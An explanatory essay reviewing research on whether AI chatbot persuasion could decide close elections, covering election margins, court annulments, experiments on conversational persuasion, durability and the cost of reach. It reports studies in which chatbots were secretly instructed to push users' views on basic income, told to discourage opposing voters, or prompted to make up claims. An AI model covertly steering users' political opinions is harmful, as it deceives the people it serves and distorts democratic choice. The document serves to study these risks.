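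An influence that doesn't decide an election isn't necessarily smaller than one that does. Bush won Florida by about 381,000 votes in 2004, so an influence that moved the lead by 21,500 votes would not have changed the result there that year. DellaVigna and Kaplan describe the effect of Fox News on the 2000 election as both "relatively small" and likely to have been decisive. These descriptions are compatible because whether an effect is decisive depends on the margin as well as the effect's size.

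The credit can't be divided up either. Fox News didn't "cause" 20 times the victory, and the influences that were large enough to be decisive don't add up to 100% of it. Many other things helped Gore, including his own campaign, and the result depended on the sum of all the influences on both sides. We can say which one decided Florida only if we specify what we are comparing it with. An official who wants to design better ballots and a regulator interested in cable television can both correctly conclude that their subject mattered.

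It is also nearly impossible to show that something did not decide a very close election. To swing Florida, Fox News needed to change 269 votes among the roughly two million cast in places it reached, an effect of about 0.014 percentage points. The standard error of DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate, a measure of how much it could be off by chance, is about 0.15 points, ten times as large. So even the null result in their earlier draft was compatible with Fox News having made Bush president. If chatbots are in wide use during the next election this close, somebody will say that they decided it. That may well be true, but it won't be evidence that chatbots are very persuasive, because a tiny effect would be enough.

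### Russian accounts in 2016

The same difficulty affects the long dispute about whether Russia made Donald Trump president. In *Cyberwar* (2018), the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson makes the best-known case that it probably did. She argues that Russian social media accounts sent messages that fitted Trump's strategic needs, encouraging his likely supporters and trying to persuade Black voters and Bernie Sanders supporters to stay at home or vote for a minor candidate. She puts great weight on a separate operation, in which Russian hackers stole emails from Democrats and WikiLeaks published them. The emails changed news coverage in the last month of the campaign and supplied questions for the televised debates. Given Trump's combined lead of about 78,000 votes in three states, she thinks the two operations together probably won him the election, but accepts that nobody can prove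 it.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds. They estimate that posts from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization that ran the campaign, may have reached 32 million Americans, but 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Self-identified strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did, and most of them presumably needed no persuading to vote for Trump. In the last month, the average user saw about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

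The researchers then checked whether people who had seen more Russian posts moved further toward Trump between April and the election, and found no meaningful relationship. Their best estimate was that the posts reduced voting for Trump by 0.18 points, with a 90% interval from a reduction of 1.15 to an increase of 0.78.

Eady and colleagues compare their numbers with Trump's lead of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they call his closest win. Michigan was closer, but Wisconsin is the right comparison because winning Michigan alone would not have made Clinton president. If the top of the interval is correct, the posts switched a net 0.78% of Twitter users from Clinton to Trump. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so if they voted at the same rate as everyone else and were spread evenly over the country, 0.16% of all voters switched, which moved the margin by about 0.33 points. That would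 have been enough to decide Michigan, but not Pennsylvania or Wisconsin, so Clinton would still have lost without the posts.

A study of this size can therefore be informative about 2016, when the margin to beat was about 85 times as wide as in Florida in 2000. But it was not an experiment, and Eady and colleagues warn that the relationships they measured may not be causal. Their data also don't cover Facebook, Instagram or the stolen emails. Their findings make it unlikely that Russian posts on Twitter decided the election, but have little bearing on Jamieson's argument about the emails, which reached even voters who had never seen a Russian account, through ordinary news coverage.

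### What courts ask

Courts sometimes have to decide whether an influence changed a result, because the law may let them annul an election if it did. Many influences can each be decisive in a close election, but courts avoid much of this problem by first asking whether anything unlawful happened. An endorsement or a cable channel can decide an election without giving the loser any legal claim. In 2000, Florida's Supreme Court threw out the lawsuits over the butterfly ballot because it ruled that the ballot wasn't illegal, so it never considered how many votes Gore had lost because of the design.

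In *Opitz v. Wrzesnewskyj* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether to annul an election in which Ted Opitz had won a Toronto seat in Parliament by 26 votes. The runner-up, Borys Wrzesnewskyj, complained of mistakes in how officials had registered voters and checked their identities. Canadian law allowed a court to annul an election over irregularities that "affected the result". A lower court had rejected 79 votes and annulled the election because that number was larger than the winning margin. This method is known as the magic number test. Ballots are secret, so nobody could know whom the 79 people had voted for, and the test in effect assumes that they all voted for the winner.

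That assumption is very generous to the loser. If each of the 79 had been equally likely to vote for either man, the chance that removing their votes would have wiped out Opitz's lead is less than 1 in 500. The Supreme Court used the magic number test anyway, though it left room for a more realistic test in future cases. But the judges held, by four to three, that qualified citizens shouldn't lose their votes because of clerical mistakes. The majority restored at least 59 of the 79 votes, which left no more than 20, so Opitz kept his seat.

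Austria's Constitutional Court applied a similar test in 2016 and reached the opposite result. Alexander Van der Bellen had won the presidency by about 31,000 votes, and officials had broken the rules for handling about 78,000 postal votes. The court found no sign that anyone had manipulated those votes, but annulled the election because there were enough of them to have changed the outcome. Van der Bellen won the rerun by more than 7 points.

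Persuasion leaves no faulty ballots to count, which makes such a test much harder to use. Romania's Constitutional Court faced this problem in December 2024, after Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled far behind, came first in the first round of the presidential election with 23% of the vote. Romanian intelligence agencies reported that a coordinated TikTok campaign had promoted him. He had declared no campaign spending. The court annulled the whole election two days before the runoff was due to end. It reasoned that the campaign had distorted voters' choices and given one candidate an unfair advantage, but it didn't estimate how many votes this had moved.

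The relevant margin wasn't especially narrow. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes, or 3.8 points, ahead of the third-place candidate, so the unlawful part of his campaign would have needed to win him roughly that many votes to put him in the runoff. His rapid rise makes that possible, but nobody has shown it. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, responded in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional cases, when violations may have affected the outcome, and shouldn't rely on secret intelligence alone. It also acknowledged that it is hard to prove an online campaign affected the outcome. A court ruling on an election allegedly swung by chatbots would have the same problem, unless someone had measured how much the chatbots influenced voters.

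## What experiments on AI persuasion have found

Step 1 of the argument, that conversations with AI move people's political views, was still in doubt in early 2025. In most earlier experiments, people read a single message from a language model, and each increase in model size added less persuasiveness than the last. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring a message to its reader nor having a conversation was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Experiments with newer models and many more participants have since shown that conversation does make a difference, and step 1 is now the best supported part of the argument.

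### Opinions on policy

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 42,357 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Many took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Each time, they rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with one of 707 political opinions on subjects from health care to national security. Most then talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for that opinion, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the same opinion again.

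The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points toward the model's side, compared with the control group. People who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues call these percentage points, but they are points on the attitude scale.

A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people about 9 scale points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message from the same model.

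The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to learn what makes AI persuasive:

| Change | Gain in scale points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (leading companies' models) | 0.6 |
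| Instructions to give many facts, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are about the same size but differ in their post-training, the further training a company gives a model after it has learned from general text. That difference in post-training changed the model's persuasiveness by more than a hundredfold increase in computing power was predicted to.

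The third and fourth rows show the effect of post-training aimed at persuasion. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and this model chose the one with the largest predicted effect. With this method, a small open model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need the largest models or permission from the companies that own them.

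Personal information made the chatbots more persuasive by much less than many people fear. The chatbots were sometimes given a participant's age, party, ideology and reasons for their opinion, but this did not add more than one point to the effect in any test.

To estimate what someone could achieve by combining the best methods, Hackenburg and colleagues selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start.

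### Candidates and votes

People may change their opinion on a policy they seldom think about more easily than their preference for president. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI dialogues could change people's preferences between candidates in three elections. Their paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, is the published version of the study that used the Harris–Trump scale. They recruited 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around their elections in 2025.

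In these three experiments, each participant talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The effects below are differences between people who talked with one candidate's chatbot and people who talked with the other's, so they combine persuasion in opposite directions. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about half the difference.

| Election | Candidate preference (scale points) | Stated votes for the first candidate (percentage points) | Stated votes for the second candidate (percentage points) |
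|---|---|---|---|
| US: Harris, Trump | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Canada: Carney, Poilievre | 10.0 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Poland, first round: Trzaskowski, Nawrocki | 9.9 | 9.5 | 6.3 |

In the last two columns, stated votes moved by roughly as many points as attitudes did. This partly answers the referees who doubted that a few points on an attitude scale would change any votes. However, the researchers hadn't planned the American vote analysis in advance, and they measured how people said they would vote today, not how they actually voted.

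David Rand, quoted in The Star's *Studies* (2025), says roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched. That is about the size of the gap between participants who talked to one candidate's chatbot and those who talked to the other's, but each chatbot had a smaller effect on its own. Compared with participants' answers before the conversation, Carney's chatbot raised his share by 5.0 percentage points, and Poilievre's raised his by 7.2.

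In the same data, Carney led by about 27 points among Canadians who had talked with the pro-Carney chatbot and by about 9 among those who had talked with the pro-Poilievre one. Half of that gap, about 9 points, is the effect of one conversation on the margin. The same calculation for the US gives about 2.6 points. Baker would need roughly 150,000 of the toy election's million voters to have such a conversation at the American rate, or about 44,000 at the Canadian rate. Both numbers assume that the effects last until election day.

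American preferences probably moved less because Americans already knew the candidates well. One referee of the draft, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, noted that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics and that Trump especially inspires strong opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. Americans' ratings before the conversation also predicted their later ratings unusually well. Lin and colleagues' statistical model, which relies mostly on those first ratings, explains 94% of the variation in the US and 79% in Canada and Poland.

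A smaller experiment in Massachusetts fits this explanation. About 500 residents discussed a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs with chatbots. Among those without a strong view, people whose chatbot argued for "yes" ended up 22.7 scale points above people whose chatbot argued for "no", about eight times the gap in the presidential experiment. Even strong opponents moved 14.8 points toward "yes", compared with a control group. A close vote on an unfamiliar question therefore looks easier to swing than an equally close presidential election. But the experiments also differed in their timing and chatbots, so familiarity may not be the whole reason.

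Lin and colleagues also asked how likely people were to vote. In the US, each chatbot raised this likelihood by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale among its own candidate's supporters. 404 Media reports that the chatbots were told to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, but they had no significant effect on those supporters. The results in Canada and Poland were weaker and less consistent.

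### Compared with experts and advertisements

If human volunteers persuaded people as well as AI does, AI would mainly make campaigning cheaper. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, compared AI systems with several groups of people. Participants in the UK each discussed one of ten policy positions by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

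| Human persuaders | Their effect (scale points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. In the first two studies, which covered everyone except the canvassers, no individual had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. A separate test found that AI also raised more money for charity than canvassers did.

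The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This suggests that AI persuades by writing very fast and arguing as well as a good debater, rather than by using some hidden psychological technique. Still, a campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down, so AI's full advantage, including its speed, is what matters in text chats. That advantage may not carry over to doorstep conversations or messages from friends, which the researchers didn't test.

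*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a campaign advertisement in an experiment with 12,988 participants in August 2025. Some participants watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds in favor of letting illegal immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges. Others talked about the policy with a chatbot, and a third group watched an unrelated video. Compared with the unrelated video, the campaign video raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

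On a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault left the campaign video blank, so Chen and colleagues used the effect of a similar ad from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. In this less direct comparison, the ad moved 5.9% of people and the chatbots moved 13.6%.

These figures are in percentage points because they measure the share of people who are supporters. Someone who went from neutral to mildly in favor counts as a full convert, which is one reason the figures are so large. The comparison is also uneven, because a typical conversation contained over 600 words from the chatbot, far more than fit into a one-minute video.

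In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models and now had them argue against each participant's view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest estimated effect, at 18.7 percentage points, and xAI's Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 were in between. The overall estimates are too imprecise to establish the exact gaps between models, but Claude also had the largest estimated effect and Grok the smallest on each issue.

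### Why more facts often persuade more

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions for their chatbots. Telling a chatbot to provide facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked worse than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also measured information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and found that persuasion was about 0.3 scale points higher for each additional claim.

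The test against human experts also linked persuasiveness to the number of claims. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

Lin and colleagues told some chatbots not to use facts. The gap between the two chatbots' audiences then fell from 10.0 to about 4 scale points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland. Chen and colleagues object that banning facts may also make a chatbot worse in other ways.

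Their own results are the main reason to doubt that using more facts always makes chatbots more persuasive. They gave their chatbots the same fact-heavy instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues had used and found no benefit overall. The estimated effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, while that of GPT-5 fell from 20.4 to 11.0. Within the conversations, citing sources and numbers had no clear link to how far people moved, but urging them to take some action, such as signing a petition, had a strong link. The persuasion may have come first, though, since a chatbot may propose action mainly to people who are already coming around.

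The evidence best fits a modest version of the theory, in which a chatbot is more persuasive when it says more of substance, but instructing it to do so can make it less persuasive if the instruction displaces what it already did well.

When the AI models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The checking model rated 81% of the claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to pack in facts. In the 500 conversations with the highest expected persuasiveness, 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

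The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But false claims don't seem to put people off either. In the test against human experts, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. Someone trying to swing an election with a chatbot would therefore gain little by making it lie or by checking its claims.

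### How long the effects last

A conversation in September can affect a November election only if some of its effect lasts until then. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the effect in the American presidential experiment remained after a month. This figure comes from relating how far each person moved at first to how far they still were from their starting point later. Comparing the two chatbots' audiences directly gives 26%, or about 0.75 scale points, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Stated votes for Harris still differed by 3.0 percentage points between the audiences, while stated votes for Trump hardly differed. The evidence that AI durably changed preferences between Harris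 and Trump is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changed them briefly.

The test against human experts had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

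Because the effect fades, a campaign that reaches people in its last week gets several times as much from each conversation as one that reaches them in spring. No participant in these studies had a series of conversations on the same subject meant to sustain the effect, and repetition might slow the decline or add to the effect.

### What the designs leave open

Because participants were randomly assigned, the researchers can be confident that the conversations caused the changes in their answers. The effect was still detectable after five to ten months, which is hard to explain if participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Rand co-wrote both the Hackenburg and Lin papers from 2025, but other teams have also found large effects. Kalla's group at Yale did so after earlier finding an older model no more persuasive than campaign ads, and Velez and colleagues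 did so with a single open conversation about basic income.

These experiments measure the effect of a conversation on people who agreed to have one. The participants were paid volunteers from online panels. One referee of Lin and colleagues' draft worried that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than other voters. Hackenburg and colleagues got nearly the same results after adjusting their sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education, but that adjustment can't correct for a difference in willingness to talk.

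Participants also had little reason to suspect a hostile campaign. Those in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and their views still shifted. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that reading a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection. If voters grow warier of political chatbots, the effects in future elections may be smaller than those measured so far.

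The control groups also make the effects look larger, because most people in them made small talk or watched an unrelated video. A voter who doesn't talk with a chatbot in October will probably see ads, read the news or argue with a relative instead. If the chatbot replaces some of that, its net effect on the vote is only the difference between its influence and the influence of what it replaced.

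The ads in Chen and colleagues' study suggest how much an effect can shrink outside a survey. One short video moved support for a policy by 13.5 percentage points when people had to watch it and answered right away. Vargiu and Nai's realistic estimate for political advertising in general is less than one percentage point of vote choice. Policy support and vote choice are different outcomes, so the ratio between these figures can't be used to scale down results for chatbots. But Hackenburg and colleagues argue that comparisons between treatments are likely to carry over from surveys better than absolute effect sizes do. If so, the finding that a conversation moves people 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as an ad is a safer guide to a real campaign than the finding that it moves them by 20 points.

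## From paid conversations to ordinary use

When researchers pay people to discuss a policy with a chatbot, they remove the main obstacle a real campaign faces, which is getting the conversation to happen at all. Step 2 of the argument claims that enough such conversations happen anyway. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two stages that they take from the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message, and can then accept or reject it. The average effect on an electorate is the product of two numbers:

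share of voters reached × average effect on those reached

If 2% of voters have a conversation that moves a net 10% of them from Adams to Baker, 0.2% of all voters switch, which is enough to tie the toy election. If the same conversation reaches only 0.1% of voters, it switches 100 votes out of a million. Survey experiments measure the net share of people whom a conversation moves, but they fix the share who have the conversation at 100%.

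### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service to measure both numbers in the same people. Like popular chatbots, it offered web search, file uploads and voice conversations. It ran on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. New users could import a file of preferences from the chatbot they already used, and had four weeks to get used to the service before the main experiment began.

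In August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, then had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly challenged their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

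The chatbot was secretly instructed to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add only one or two sentences for or against basic income where they fit. It could do this at most once per conversation, and had to leave the subject out if it didn't fit.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected people to be easy to persuade about it. Politicians rarely discuss it, so few Americans have firm opinions, and it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it. A nonprofit chaired by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has studied it as a response to AI taking people's jobs.

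Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to all three groups' daily news summary and put suggested questions about money on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention of basic income. Without these changes, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

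| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on the imaginary ballot, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from chance. It passes the researchers' preregistered test for movement in the intended direction only, but the ordinary two-sided confidence interval reaches zero. The researchers also detected no effect in seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks, each with a single question about basic income.

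### Why the covert effect was ten times smaller

Limited reach explains only part of the difference. The secret instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Assuming the instruction affected opinions only through these conversations, its estimated effect on the people it reached is 0.068 standard deviations. Reaching everyone would therefore have doubled the covert effect, but left it at about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

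Timing probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas a covert remark about basic income might have come weeks before the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before that survey. Among them, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, twice that in the whole sample. When the researchers widened the window to a week, the estimate fell to 0.087. People chose their own topics, so those with recent openings may have differed from the others, but the pattern is consistent with a passing remark losing much of its effect within days.

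That leaves a factor of about two and a half to explain, and the message itself is an obvious possible explanation. The sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one. The covert arguments against basic income often began by conceding its benefits.

An earlier test on the same service supports this explanation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It secretly argued to some of them that social media is good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the subject was different, but secret persuasion seems to work considerably better when people are already talking about the subject.

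More exposure to the arguments for or against basic income didn't produce a larger effect. Velez and colleagues replayed participants' conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to make those arguments. The top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their views didn't change more than the bottom third's.

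This finding is weaker evidence than it seems. The covert group averaged about 1.2 persuasive conversations per person, so if every conversation had the same effect, each moved people by less than 0.03 standard deviations. The top third would then have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the bottom third. The experiment could barely distinguish an effect of 0.034 from zero in its whole sample, so it had little chance of detecting a difference that small between subgroups.

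### Suspicion, and what a determined company could do

Some users noticed the persuasion. Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, the covert group agreed more strongly that the service was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 on each question). They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but the researchers were paying them to keep chatting, so this is only weak evidence that a company's users would stay if it tried to persuade them.

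Arguing harder would make the effort much easier to notice. People who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than other people rated a chatbot that discussed autumn. In a simulation, Velez and colleagues wrote openly persuasive replies to messages that the covert chatbot had answered. A model trained to predict which replies users like picked the covert reply in 67% of cases.

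The experiment may exaggerate what a company could achieve secretly. Basic income was an easy subject for persuasion, and the researchers paid participants to use the service often and changed it to create openings for persuasion. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited enrolled, and those who did were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters in general. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on polarized issues and in prominent elections.

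Other features of the study may have made the effect smaller than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers added a paragraph to the model's instructions, but a company could train a model specifically to persuade, and its users might have trusted it for years. The participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have put them on guard. The researchers canceled a planned follow-up survey because the first result was so small, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted.

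The arithmetic supports their remark that effects of this size could matter in a close election. If 0.36 standard deviations corresponds to 21 points on the imaginary ballot, then 0.034 corresponds to about 2 points, twice the direct estimate. But the shift across a whole electorate would be only that effect multiplied by the share of voters who used the biased chatbot regularly.

### Buying an audience

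A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to persuade people to talk to one. Chen and colleagues compared the cost of three ways to do this with the cost of YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. They bought ads on Meta's social networks that invited people to chat about a policy, bought similar ads that offered $1 for a conversation, and looked at the price of recruiting people through Prolific, a panel of paid survey participants.

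| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ad inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The 5 points come from their own experiment, in which a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 points. About 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

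The last row assumes an effect 100 times smaller because people pay less attention to ads in real life than in a survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest answer for the ad but assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect, which they acknowledge may overstate the chatbot's effect.

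This choice determines which method looks cheaper. If a fraction *d* of the survey effect survives, showing the ad once persuades 0.05 × *d* voters and costs $0.05, so each persuaded voter costs $1/*d*. That is $100 if *d* is 1%, but about $7 if *d* is 14%, the experts' median. The chatbot is cheaper only if *d* is below about 2%. Newer chatbots are more persuasive than the ones in this study. But even if they had 2.3 times the effect of an ad, the most favorable ratio in the later experiments, each persuaded voter would cost more than $20.

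The chatbot figures may also be too low because people on survey panels are unusually easy to engage. Chen and colleagues noticed this when comparing transcripts from Prolific and Meta. Velez and colleagues similarly found that one open conversation about basic income moved people from Prolific by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude, compared with 0.36 among the registered voters in their main experiment.

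Scale is a bigger problem than price. Of the 8,253 people shown the Meta ad offering $1, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, an ad shown to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes. If those were switched votes spread evenly across the country, they would have reversed the 2000 presidential election, but not those of 2016, 2020 or 2024, each of which would have taken around half a million switched votes or more.

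At the prices in the test, those 57,000 votes would cost about $4 million. *Don't Panic Yet* puts the cost of the 2024 election cycle at more than $15 billion. It is more likely that the assumed effect is too large than that campaigns have overlooked such a bargain.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that an ordinary message with a huge audience usually has more influence than a very persuasive one with an ordinary audience. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely that many times as persuasive as an average one. This puts chatbots that have to recruit their own audience at a disadvantage. They persuade perhaps twice as well as an ad, but more than 99% of the people invited to talk to one don't.

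### The record of older campaigns

Political scientists had seen large effects shrink outside the laboratory long before chatbots. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments on campaign contact with nine of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). According to *Don't Panic Yet*, the average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero in both sets. They did find some persuasion when campaigns contacted voters long before an election and researchers measured the effect immediately, but it faded.

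Canvassing is also a conversation, and professional canvassers changed people's policy opinions in the paid text chats that compared them with AI. Yet the average effect found for campaign contact is zero. Some of this difference arises because the chats were about policies, while campaign contact is about candidates. But AI's larger effects were measured in the same kind of paid chat, so they could also shrink in ordinary use.

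*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, reports 59 experiments with ads from the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants had to watch the ads, so low reach can't explain why the effects were small. Viewers mostly didn't accept the message. Velez and colleagues note that a campaign ad's effect on how much people like a candidate is about as large as the effect of their eight weeks of covert persuasion.

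A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram removed political ads from people's feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election. According to *Don't Panic Yet*, this had no detectable effect on what they thought of the candidates. That doesn't prove the ads were useless, because participants stopped seeing both sides' ads at once.

An average effect of zero across 49 field experiments makes it very unlikely that campaign contact usually moves votes by 5 points, but it doesn't rule out the tiny effects that could decide a very close election. These older experiments are therefore a good reason to lower estimates based on paid conversations, but not to lower them to zero.

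### Fading and repetition

Persuasion by a chatbot doesn't seem to last longer than other persuasion. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with the teacher's video, 57% of the chatbot's effect on answers to three immigration questions remained after five weeks, compared with 56% of the video's. The effect of the covert conversations about social media on attitudes fell from 0.17 standard deviations at first to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

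In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with short news articles and video clips from partisan channels and found that some effects lasted about a week. One earlier study they review found that about half of the effect disappeared within ten days and the rest lasted up to a month, but others, on campaign advertising and several other subjects, found that most of the effect disappeared quickly.

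An everyday chatbot can repeat its message. If each repetition added as much as the first, a small weekly effect could become large over a year. But in the few experiments on repeated exposure that Baum and colleagues found, a second dose added less than the first or nothing. They also calculate that properly testing whether effects accumulate would need an unrealistic number of participants. The weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues show no growth over eight weeks, but the effect was so small that the surveys could easily have missed slow growth. Years of gentle steering could still add up to a larger effect, and experiments of the usual size probably can't settle whether they do.

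### The skeptics' case, and growing use

In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay give several reasons why reach will stay low. Voters already see far more political content than they can absorb, and AI doesn't give them more time for it. Most people get their political news from a few sources they already trust. Those who want misleading content can find plenty without AI, and others mostly ignore it. Even voters who pay attention have loyalties formed over many years.

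In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon adds that people discount information from politicians and news outlets they dislike, and will probably do the same with chatbots. *Don't Panic Yet* compares this to the way many conspiracy theorists dismiss Wikipedia as biased.

The argument about scarce attention is very strong when applied to AI-generated ads and articles, which compete with everything else on a screen. It is weaker when applied to a chatbot that a voter has chosen to consult, since that voter is already paying attention. How much this weakens the skeptics' case depends on how often voters consult chatbots.

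In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analyzed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. It published new figures a month after the vote in *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

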